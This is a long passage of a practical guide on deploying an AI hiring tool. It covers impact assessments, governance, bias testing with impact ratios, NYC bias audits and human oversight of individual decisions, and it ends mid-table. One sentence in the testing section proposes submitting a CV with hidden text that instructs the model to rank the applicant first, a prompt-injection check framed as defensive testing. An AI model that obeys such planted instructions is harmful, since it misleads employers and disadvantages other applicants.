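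The later attestation does little to correct this. Loeb & Loeb's *California's ADMT Regulations* gives 1 April 2028 as the deadline for businesses to attest to the California Privacy Protection Agency that they carried out their assessments for the previous two years. An executive can truthfully attest to a superficial assessment, and the agency can find out only by requesting and reading it.

Colorado will not require an impact assessment. Its 2024 AI Act would have required one, but businesses objected to the burden, and the law that replaced it relies on disclosure and individual rights. A deployer in Colorado still needs to know the tool's weaknesses, because discrimination law applies to decisions made with the tool.

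### What NIST and ISO add

These legal assessments focus on a company's decision to adopt a system and the harm the system could do to individuals. Two voluntary standards cover more of the work around that decision.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (the setting and the people affected), "measure" (testing) and "manage" (responding to the risks). Organisations that use it decide how much risk they will tolerate and, under "manage", whether to deploy. They can also use it to make decisions about tools outside the legal categories, such as a chatbot that gives customers safety advice about power tools.

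The framework does not set acceptable error rates, and nobody certifies compliance with it. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq points out that technical frameworks such as NIST's also leave open who is liable, what counts as sufficient evidence and how to enforce a contract. The retailer can best use the framework as a list of questions to answer before the lawyers complete the official forms.

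ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. Its main contribution is to make organisations return to their assessments, record failures and correct them, whereas a legal assessment can go unreviewed after launch.

An outside auditor can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, and vendors often display the certificate. The auditor checks how the organisation manages AI, usually by sampling its records, so the certificate does not establish that a particular hiring tool is accurate, treats women and men equally or suits warehouse jobs. It also covers only a stated scope, which may exclude the product being sold. The retailer should ask for that scope and, even if it includes the product, for the tool's test results.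 Whether following such a standard helps in court is a separate question.

### Whether assessments change decisions

Little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows how often an impact assessment leads a company to reject or redesign a system. Most of the available evidence concerns the quality of the assessments. Mantelero's analysis of data protection assessments, as Rijo quotes it, found that attention to rights other than data protection was "limited". An assessment of hiring software could therefore cover encryption and retention periods thoroughly but hardly mention discrimination. Mantelero was proposing an alternative method, so he had a reason to stress the shortcomings of the old one, but his criticism is consistent with the origins of data protection assessments in privacy law.

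The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), called for clear and consistent guidance on fundamental rights assessments. The Commission's draft form partly meets that request, and the Commission has invited deployers to try it on their own systems. The trial should reveal confusing questions, but it will show little about how the form affects decisions unless participants also report what they changed.

Colorado's repeal is weak evidence on either side, because legislators dropped the assessments before anyone could observe whether they prevented harm.

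A risk assessment may well become mere paperwork, because the company that writes it also profits from the tool and often starts writing after it has signed the contract. A long form can make this worse. The DPD en xarxa template runs to 64 pages, and a compliance officer can complete much of it with standard paragraphs. Still, if the form includes a question about who will be harmed, at least one person has to consider it, and a regulator can later compare the written answer with what happened.

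A company can check whether its risk assessments affect its decisions by recording what each one changed. If it assesses forty systems and approves them all unaltered, it has reason to suspect that the assessments are a formality. Alternatively, staff may have dropped their worst ideas because they expected an assessment. Keeping a log of withdrawn proposals would help the company distinguish between these explanations.

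### Who decides

The AI Act does not specify who within a deployer must approve a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its voluntary code for general-purpose AI, offers a useful pattern. It divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets that division and relates it to good practice in other safety-critical industries. Both documents concern providers of the most advanced models and the large-scale risks of those models. The division still suits a retailer because it addresses a common conflict of interest, in which the manager who wants a product also judges whether it is safe.

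At the retailer, the four responsibilities could look like this:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What that person or body does |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of human resources | Proposes the tool, manages its risks and responds when something goes wrong |
| Support and monitoring | Head of compliance | Carries out or checks the assessment and follows the results |
| Assurance | Internal audit, with an outside auditor if needed | Checks whether the safeguards exist and work, and reports to the board |
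| Oversight | The board's audit committee | Supervises the whole arrangement and settles disputes |

The code does not allow the executive in charge of support and monitoring to also run the business activities that create the risk. The retailer's head of compliance should therefore not have hiring targets or report to the head of human resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) judges developers by similar criteria, including whether they have an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee for risk.

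Smaller companies can simplify this. The code lets them assign oversight to one board member and have the board periodically review the risk work. In a shop with twelve employees, the owner will probably make the decision, but someone who does not do the hiring can read the assessment first and raise any objections.

People assigned to manage risk can achieve little without resources, which the code lists as staff, money, computing power and access to information. A head of compliance cannot check the tool without access to the vendor contract or a sample of rejected applications. She also needs to hear from recruiters, who may be the first to notice strange rankings. Under the code, signs of a healthy risk culture include staff who feel comfortable raising concerns and managers who act on them.

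The head of human resources could propose using an ordinary high-risk tool, and the head of compliance could approve or block it. If they disagree, or if a high risk would remain after the safeguards, the audit committee should decide. In Germany, the retailer may also need the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents employees, because the council must agree to guidelines for selecting job applicants, including those that an AI system draws up.

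The board needs only a one- or two-page summary of the assessment. It should cover what the tool will decide and for how many people, the worst plausible harm, and the test results alongside the limits the company set beforehand. It should also list the questions the vendor did not answer, the remaining risk, and the name of the executive who accepts that risk. If the head of compliance objected, the board should read the objection in her own words, because the tool's sponsor is likely to soften it in a summary.

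### The retailer's assessment

Suppose 4,000 of the retailer's 10,000 applicants want warehouse jobs and the vendor built its tool for office and shop work. The table shows a short assessment with invented figures. The numbers outside the warehouse row refer to the other 6,000 applicants.

| Harm | People exposed each year | Likelihood | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable rankings for warehouse jobs | 4,000 | High | Recruiters fill these jobs without the tool | None from the tool |
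| Lower ranks for career gaps, which particularly affects parents, carers and people who have been ill | 900 | High, since the tool scores continuous employment | Vendor switches off this factor, and the retailer tests the effect | Medium, because other details can reveal a gap |
| Misread CVs, especially those with foreign qualifications | 240 | Medium | Recruiters read any CV that the tool cannot process fully | Low to medium, because some errors go unnoticed |
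| Rejection without proper review | 6,000 | High in busy months | Recruiters have scheduled time to read applications | Medium |
| Vendor uses applicants' data for its own purposes | 6,000 | Low | Contract forbids it and requires deletion | Low |

The assessment has already changed the plan, since the tool will no longer be used on 4,000 people. Career gaps remain the biggest concern. If the tool wrongly denied interviews to one in five of those 900 applicants, it would harm 180 people a year. Recruiters also misjudge people with career gaps, so the retailer should compare that figure with the number they wrongly turn away now. If they turn away 100 a year, the tool would wrongly turn away 80 more. If they turn away 300, the tool could be an improvement, although 180 people would still have reason to complain.

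The retailer then writes down when it will not deploy:

- It will not use the tool if the vendor has not disclosed the underlying model and its known limits in writing by 1 March 2027.
- It will not rank applicants for any type of job where a test on past applications shows a difference between groups above the limit set before the test, unless the vendor corrects the fault and the tool passes a new test.
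- It will not use the tool in any country where recruiters lack the hours to read the applications that it ranks low.

Only the audit committee can change these conditions, and it must record its reasons. The retailer sets them before it sees the test results because a manager who has already trained staff and bought licences will be tempted to accept a disappointing result. The retailer also keeps enough recruiters to continue hiring without the tool, because it would struggle to enforce the conditions if it had already let them go.

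## Testing the system on the deployer's own cases

A vendor's accuracy figures may not hold for the retailer even if the vendor tested the tool on similar applicants. The retailer's application forms may lack details the vendor's test data included, and its recruiters may choose a different cut-off score or use the scores for a purpose the vendor never tested. Any of these differences can change how often the tool is wrong, so the retailer should test the tool on its own past applications before relying on the rankings.

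### What hospitals learned from a sepsis model

The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

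In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes these figures and reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three outside studies of the model. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same network.

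In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. They suggest that the first version may have done badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own figures.

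Even when a model has a good AUROC, a hospital still has to work out where to set its alerts. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had copied the second's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model locally. All four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study does not show how well the model works without tuning. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

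The result also depends on what the tester counts. At the Michigan hospital, 13% of the patients the new model flagged during their stay developed sepsis. When the researchers counted every prediction separately and looked only four hours ahead, the figure was 2%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such models for not validating them comprehensively. A hiring tool raises a similar problem if one person applies for ten vacancies, because the tester can count one applicant or ten applications.

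### Running the test

The retailer needs recent applications that the vendor did not use to build or tune the tool, and the right answer for each. Right answers are harder to get in hiring than in medicine, because the retailer knows how well the people it hired have worked but never saw the people it rejected do the job. If it uses its recruiters' past decisions as the right answers, the tool will score well for copying their prejudices. Instead, the retailer should have two recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores or the original decisions, and have a third settle disagreements. Hiding names and ages makes the judgments fairer.

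The retailer sets its pass marks before anyone sees the results. It might require the tool to advance at least 70% of the applicants whom the recruiters consider suitable. For each type of job, it might also require the group with the lowest selection rate to advance at no less than 90% of the rate of the group with the highest. No law sets these numbers. The retailer could base the 70% mark on how many suitable people its recruiters overlook today. The test should use the cut-off the retailer plans to use in practice, since a tool can work well at one cut-off and badly at another.

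Next, the retailer counts how many suitable people the tool rejects and how many unsuitable people it advances, both overall and by group. Suppose the recruiters judge 400 applications and find 120 suitable applicants, 75 under 40 and 45 aged 40 or over. The tool rejects 15 from each group. It advances 75% of suitable applicants overall, which is above the pass mark, but it rejects 20% of the suitable younger applicants and 33% of the suitable older ones.

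That gap of 13 percentage points could still be due to chance. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is about 8 points. So the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. With four times as many applications and the same rates, it would be 3.3 standard errors. The retailer should therefore choose a sample large enough to test its smallest group reliably.

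Ordinary applications may not show how the tool handles unusual ones, so the retailer also needs to create test applications. These can include foreign diplomas, scanned pages and CVs with long career breaks. The retailer can also resubmit a CV with only the name or graduation year changed and compare the scores. If the tool uses a language model, the retailer should submit the same CV several times to check whether the score is stable, and try one with hidden text that instructs the model to rank the applicant first.

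Finally, the retailer records the version of the tool, the model it runs on, the cases, the cut-off, the pass marks and the results, including any failures. If the vendor changes the model, the retailer needs the old record to compare the two versions.

### The retailer's age gap

The retailer can test selection rates on far more cases, because it does not need a recruiter's judgment for each one. Suppose it runs the tool on all 10,000 of last year's applications, including those for warehouse jobs. The tool advances 1,800 of the 6,000 applicants under 40 (30%) and 840 of the 4,000 aged 40 or over (21%).

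The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so here it is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. If older applicants had advanced at the younger group's rate, 1,200 of them would have advanced, 360 more than did.

Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap. The tool advances 26.4% of all applicants, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.264 × 0.736 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)), or about 0.009. The gap of 0.09 is ten times as large.

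The retailer has already decided not to use the tool for warehouse jobs, so it also needs separate results for each type of job:

| Jobs | Under 40 | 40 or over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 840 of 4,000 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Shop and office | 1,440 of 4,000 (36%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 0.83 |
| Warehouse | 360 of 2,000 (18%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 0.67 |

Part of the overall gap arises because half of the older applicants want warehouse jobs, compared with a third of the younger ones, and the tool advances fewer people for those jobs. In the shop and office jobs where the retailer plans to use the tool, the ratio is 0.83, still below the retailer's pass mark of 0.90. The six-point gap in those jobs is 4.6 standard errors.

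These rates do not show why older people do worse. They might less often have the skills the jobs require, or the tool might penalise career gaps or long-past graduation dates. The retailer can investigate by varying the gaps and dates in otherwise identical CVs, and by comparing how often the tool rejects suitable applicants in each age group. If the vendor fixes a fault, the retailer should repeat the test on fresh applications, because a vendor can adjust a tool until it passes on a known set of cases. The disparity also carries legal risk, since applicants over 40 are suing over this kind of disparity in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about hiring software.

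### The four-fifths rule

American employers often compare the impact ratio with 0.8. Under federal guidelines on employee selection, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines apply this test to race, sex and ethnic group, so employers who apply it to age do so by analogy. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has called the test "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

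The rule works badly for small groups. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.6, but it would be 0.8 if one more woman advanced. In large groups, a tool can pass even though the gap is clearly real, as with the retailer's shop and office jobs. The rule is also lenient when most people advance. If 98% of one group and 90% of another advance, the ratio is 0.92, although the second group's rejection rate is five times as high. Because the ratio doesn't take into account who is suitable, a tool that picked people at random would usually pass.

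In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law against practices that are discriminatory only in their effects, which made a federal investigation based on the four-fifths rule less likely. Applicants can still bring claims against such practices themselves under the Civil Rights Act, and states have their own discrimination laws. German law also prohibits indirect age discrimination and sets no numerical threshold for it. The retailer therefore should not treat 0.8 as a safe level anywhere.

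### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company cannot compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. Age and sex are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, so the retailer can usually test for age and sex gaps under the normal data protection rules. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special categories" of data, which the GDPR prohibits companies from processing unless an exception applies.

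The Digital Omnibus, the European Union regulation amending the AI Act, added such an exception in July 2026. The new Article 4a lets deployers process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Legislators extended it because a deployer's own actions can also cause bias.

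A deployer that relies on Article 4a has to meet all of these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the deployer protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes);
- only authorised people can see the data, and the deployer documents their access;
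- no other party receives the data or has access to it;
- the deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the deployer's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Because of the ban on access by other parties, the retailer cannot send the vendor a list of applicants with their ethnic origins. It can instead obtain the tool's scores, match them with the sensitive data on its own systems and send back only the totals for each group. An outside auditor might also count as another party, so a retailer that wants one should take legal advice first.

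Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias, and it does not supply the data needed to do so. The retailer would probably have to ask applicants about their ethnic origin in a voluntary questionnaire, and many would not answer. Gerchick and colleagues show how much such gaps can matter by calculating the highest and lowest selection rates possible given the missing answers. Suppose the tool advances 40 of 100 known members of a group, the most-selected group's rate is 50%, and another 50 applicants did not answer. The reported impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. If all 50 belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate would be 40 ÷ 150 and the ratio 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150 and the ratio 1.2. Neither extreme is likely, but the true ratio could be well above or below the reported 0.8.

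### What the law requires

None of the AI laws that apply to the retailer specifies a test like the one above. The closest provision is Article 26(4) of the AI Act, which will require deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control that data. The retailer controls its application form, its job descriptions and any past hiring records it gives the vendor for tuning the tool, but not the data the vendor used to train the tool. Although Article 26(4) concerns input data, a company can hardly know whether its data suits a tool without examining the tool's outputs.

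US bank regulators give more detailed advice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. Under it, banks generally validate a model before first using it. A bank that urgently needs the model sooner should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks also compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model when the results fall outside the limits they have set. People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model. The guidance also covers models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

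The guidance is not binding, however. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of those technologies. The guidance also defines model risk as the danger of adverse financial consequences, so a credit model could satisfy a bank's validators while treating some borrowers unfairly. Even so, the retailer could copy most of the procedure.

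The US health rule, issued in 2024, implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024) requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule does not prescribe a test, but a hospital that has never compared a tool's errors between groups would struggle to show that it made a reasonable effort.

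The rule's section on decision tools is still in force. A federal court struck down the provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the US health department's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule stands. Enforcement is less certain. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but after the department reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the department's intentions as unclear.

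### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City goes further and makes testing compulsory. Its Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

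The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not cover age, so the retailer's tool could go through a New York audit without anyone noticing that it advances 30% of younger applicants and 21% of older ones. For tools that give scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median, which can be far from the employer's cut-off. If only the top 5% get an interview, women could be as likely as men to score above the median and still be rare among those interviewed. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

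Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, for instance because the employer gives the score more weight than any other factor. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet that definition, so two companies with the same software can reach different answers. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have hidden the audit deep in their websites or sent notices by email.

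Employers also have a reason not to publish. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit with poor results could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination claim. *Null Compliance* suggests that this freedom not to publish may explain why nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, some of them from the same report, published up to early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to count it in the 53%. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants.

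Many of the audits also revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Auditors can use invented test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports did. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats real applicants.

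In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the details. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

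Local Law 144 is the main natural experiment with compulsory bias audits, but it cannot show whether audits reduce discrimination, because nobody has reliable figures on hiring outcomes with and without them. It is good evidence that a duty to publish achieves little when companies decide whether the duty applies to them and officials rarely check. A better law would require bias tests on the employer's own applicants, include age and disability in those tests, and make employers file the results with the regulator.

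Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, though a study of employees could easily leave out applicants the tools rejected.

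## Human oversight of individual decisions

Even a tool that passes its tests will get some applicants wrong. The retailer's tool met its 70% pass mark while rejecting one suitable applicant in four. Human oversight is meant to catch such errors before they harm anyone. Experiments suggest people are not very good at this, so a deployer has to organise the review carefully and check that it works.

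### What the AI Act requires

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these terms. At the retailer, a competent recruiter knows the job and understands what a score of 62 means. Her training should cover the tool's known weaknesses, such as its treatment of career gaps. She has authority if she can move a rejected applicant to the interview list without asking her manager. Support includes enough time and someone who responds when she reports a strange pattern.

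The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that reviewers with formal authority to override a system may not dare to use it, in case the system later turns out to have been right. It also describes how England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

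The recruiter's ability to oversee the tool also depends on how the provider built it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff for this. But if the tool deletes low-ranked applications before anyone can open them, training the recruiter will not help, so the retailer should ask the vendor to demonstrate an override before buying the tool.

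Article 14 also requires the provider to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act mentions this bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls several of its causes, including workload and training. They argue that deployers must also address those causes, and that a warning in the manual is not enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The Act does not state either conclusion.

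The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions already apply in Germany. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority issued guidance on what counts as meaningful human intervention under those rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A recruiter who only checks that the tool added up its points correctly would not meet that standard.

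### AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to all deployers, including a shop whose staff use only a chatbot. It originally required deployers to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Since the European Union amended the article in July 2026, deployers have had to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones.

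The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that companies do not need certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer. It recommends that they record the training's type, content and duration, and who took part. The retailer might note that 14 recruiters and two agency workers attended a three-hour workshop on reading the tool's scores and overriding them. The agency workers belong in the record because the duty covers anyone who operates AI on the company's behalf. The regulator also recommends refresher training when systems change, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

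For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 because it requires human overseers to have the necessary competence. The retailer might satisfy Article 4 by sending a recruiter to a workshop, but if she learned nothing there, it could not assign her to oversee the ranking tool. A short test on past applications, including some that were wrongly ranked, would show whether she is ready.

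### Whether reviewers correct the machine

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to pick job candidates to interview. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people. Two white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified, included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants chose once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked CVs.

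The analysis covers 1,526 decisions. For well-paid jobs, these are the estimated chances that a participant would pick more white candidates than others:

| AI recommendations | Chance of picking mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 75% |
| Extremely in favour of white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 25% |
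| Extremely in favour of the other group | 9% |

Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted towards them, and hiring experience made no significant difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

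Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was clearly wrong. The bias was visible only across many decisions, so a careful recruiter reviewing applications one at a time could easily have missed it. Individual review therefore cannot replace comparing selection rates between groups. The equal qualifications also limit what deployers can learn from the experiment, since participants lost nothing by following the AI and might have resisted plainly bad advice. Another limitation is that participants had only about a minute for each qualified CV.

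In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between two applicants, twelve times each. A third had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how sex and nationality affected each grade.

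The warning did not make the professionals more cautious, as they were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The generic AI's bias still influenced them. Participants had favoured women without AI, but they favoured men with the generic AI. They also lost much of the benefit of the AI's predictions by often ignoring it. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their pay depended on how well the people they chose had done in a simple task, and most would have earned more by always following the AI.

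Expertise does not seem to solve the problem either. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Participants in the two hiring experiments differed in how closely they followed AI, perhaps because the American participants chose between equally good candidates and had little else to base a decision on. People did not reliably separate good advice from bad in either experiment. Neither experiment measured what share of wrongful rejections a recruiter would overturn. The retailer needs that figure most and will have to measure it itself. It can also give recruiters clear instructions on when to override the tool, which the European participants asked for in follow-up interviews. For example, it might tell recruiters to advance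 anyone whose CV shows a required skill that the tool missed.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

A rule requiring human review could make a bad system look safe if reviewers miss most errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument based on a survey of 41 policies. According to Green, people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, but the policies still make governments feel secure enough to adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can then blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

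Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The best defence of human oversight is that it can be one safeguard among several. Article 14 of the AI Act aims it particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Without a reviewer, the tool would be no better, and a wrongly rejected applicant would have to rely on an appeal. People can also handle cases that fit no pattern. The Berlin research institute HIIG concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, treats accountability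 and empathy as purposes of oversight, alongside correcting bias.

This reply works only if the oversight is effective, and Green doubts that it is. His demand for evidence is therefore sound, and a private company can meet it by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch before relying on them. Democratic approval suits public agencies better than private companies, although a works council can play a similar part in a German company.

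The EDPS takes a position close to Green's in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises fixing the underlying problem before putting the system into use. It also recommends investigating the causes of a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat. For example, if a recruiter approved 400 rejections in an afternoon, the retailer should find out who assigned her that many.

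### Ways to organise the review

Reviewing every case can catch both suitable applicants whom the tool rejects and unsuitable ones whom it advances. It makes most sense when decisions are few and serious. Reviewing all of 10,000 job applications takes about as long as hiring without the tool. The EDPS checklist recommends at least two reviewers working independently for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings.

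Reviewing only the rejections focuses on the people most likely to be harmed. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant takes an hour of the retailer's time, and the interviewer will probably notice the mistake, but nobody meets a suitable applicant whom the tool rejects. The harm can also extend beyond one employer. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes research on 4 million applications to 150 employers that used the same vendor's tool. The research found that such tools shut the same people out wherever they applied.

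A weakness of this method is that the recruiter knows the tool rejected everyone in the pile, which can influence her own decisions. The retailer can reduce that influence by mixing in some applicants the tool advanced and hiding the tool's decisions until she has made hers.

Reviewing only a sample of decisions costs much less. The checklist gives 10% of decisions as an example and says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often a tool is wrong, and may be enough when errors are minor and easy to reverse, as with a program that sorts customer emails. In hiring, it leaves most wrongly rejected applicants without help, unless the errors in the sample reveal a fault that the retailer can correct for everyone.

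Reviewers can also decide before they see the tool's answer, which Green discusses as a possible improvement to oversight. A recruiter who sees a low score first may look for reasons to agree with it, whereas one who has already judged the applicant suitable needs a reason to change her mind. This takes longer than glancing at a recommendation and does not remove the recruiter's own prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' choices reflected their personal preferences with or without AI, so the retailer should hide names and ages here, as in its tests.

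With any of these methods, the review must happen before the decision takes effect. If an AI agent ranks applicants and also sends the rejection emails, the retailer should make the agent wait for a recruiter's approval before sending them. A reviewer who reads the agent's log the next morning can apologise to an applicant, but the applicant may already have accepted another job.

### How many hours it takes

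In the retailer's test on last year's 10,000 applications, the tool rejected 7,360 people. Reviewing all of the rejections at four minutes each would take about 491 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work. Suppose 368 of the rejections (5%) are wrong. Reviewers who spot 30% of these errors would correct about 110, and reviewers who spot 80% would correct about 294. These rates are hypothetical, and 5% may be too low, since the figure appeared closer to 10% in the retailer's earlier sample of 400 applications.

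| Review method | Hours | Rescued if reviewers spot 30% | Rescued if reviewers spot 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 applications | 667 | 110 | 294 |
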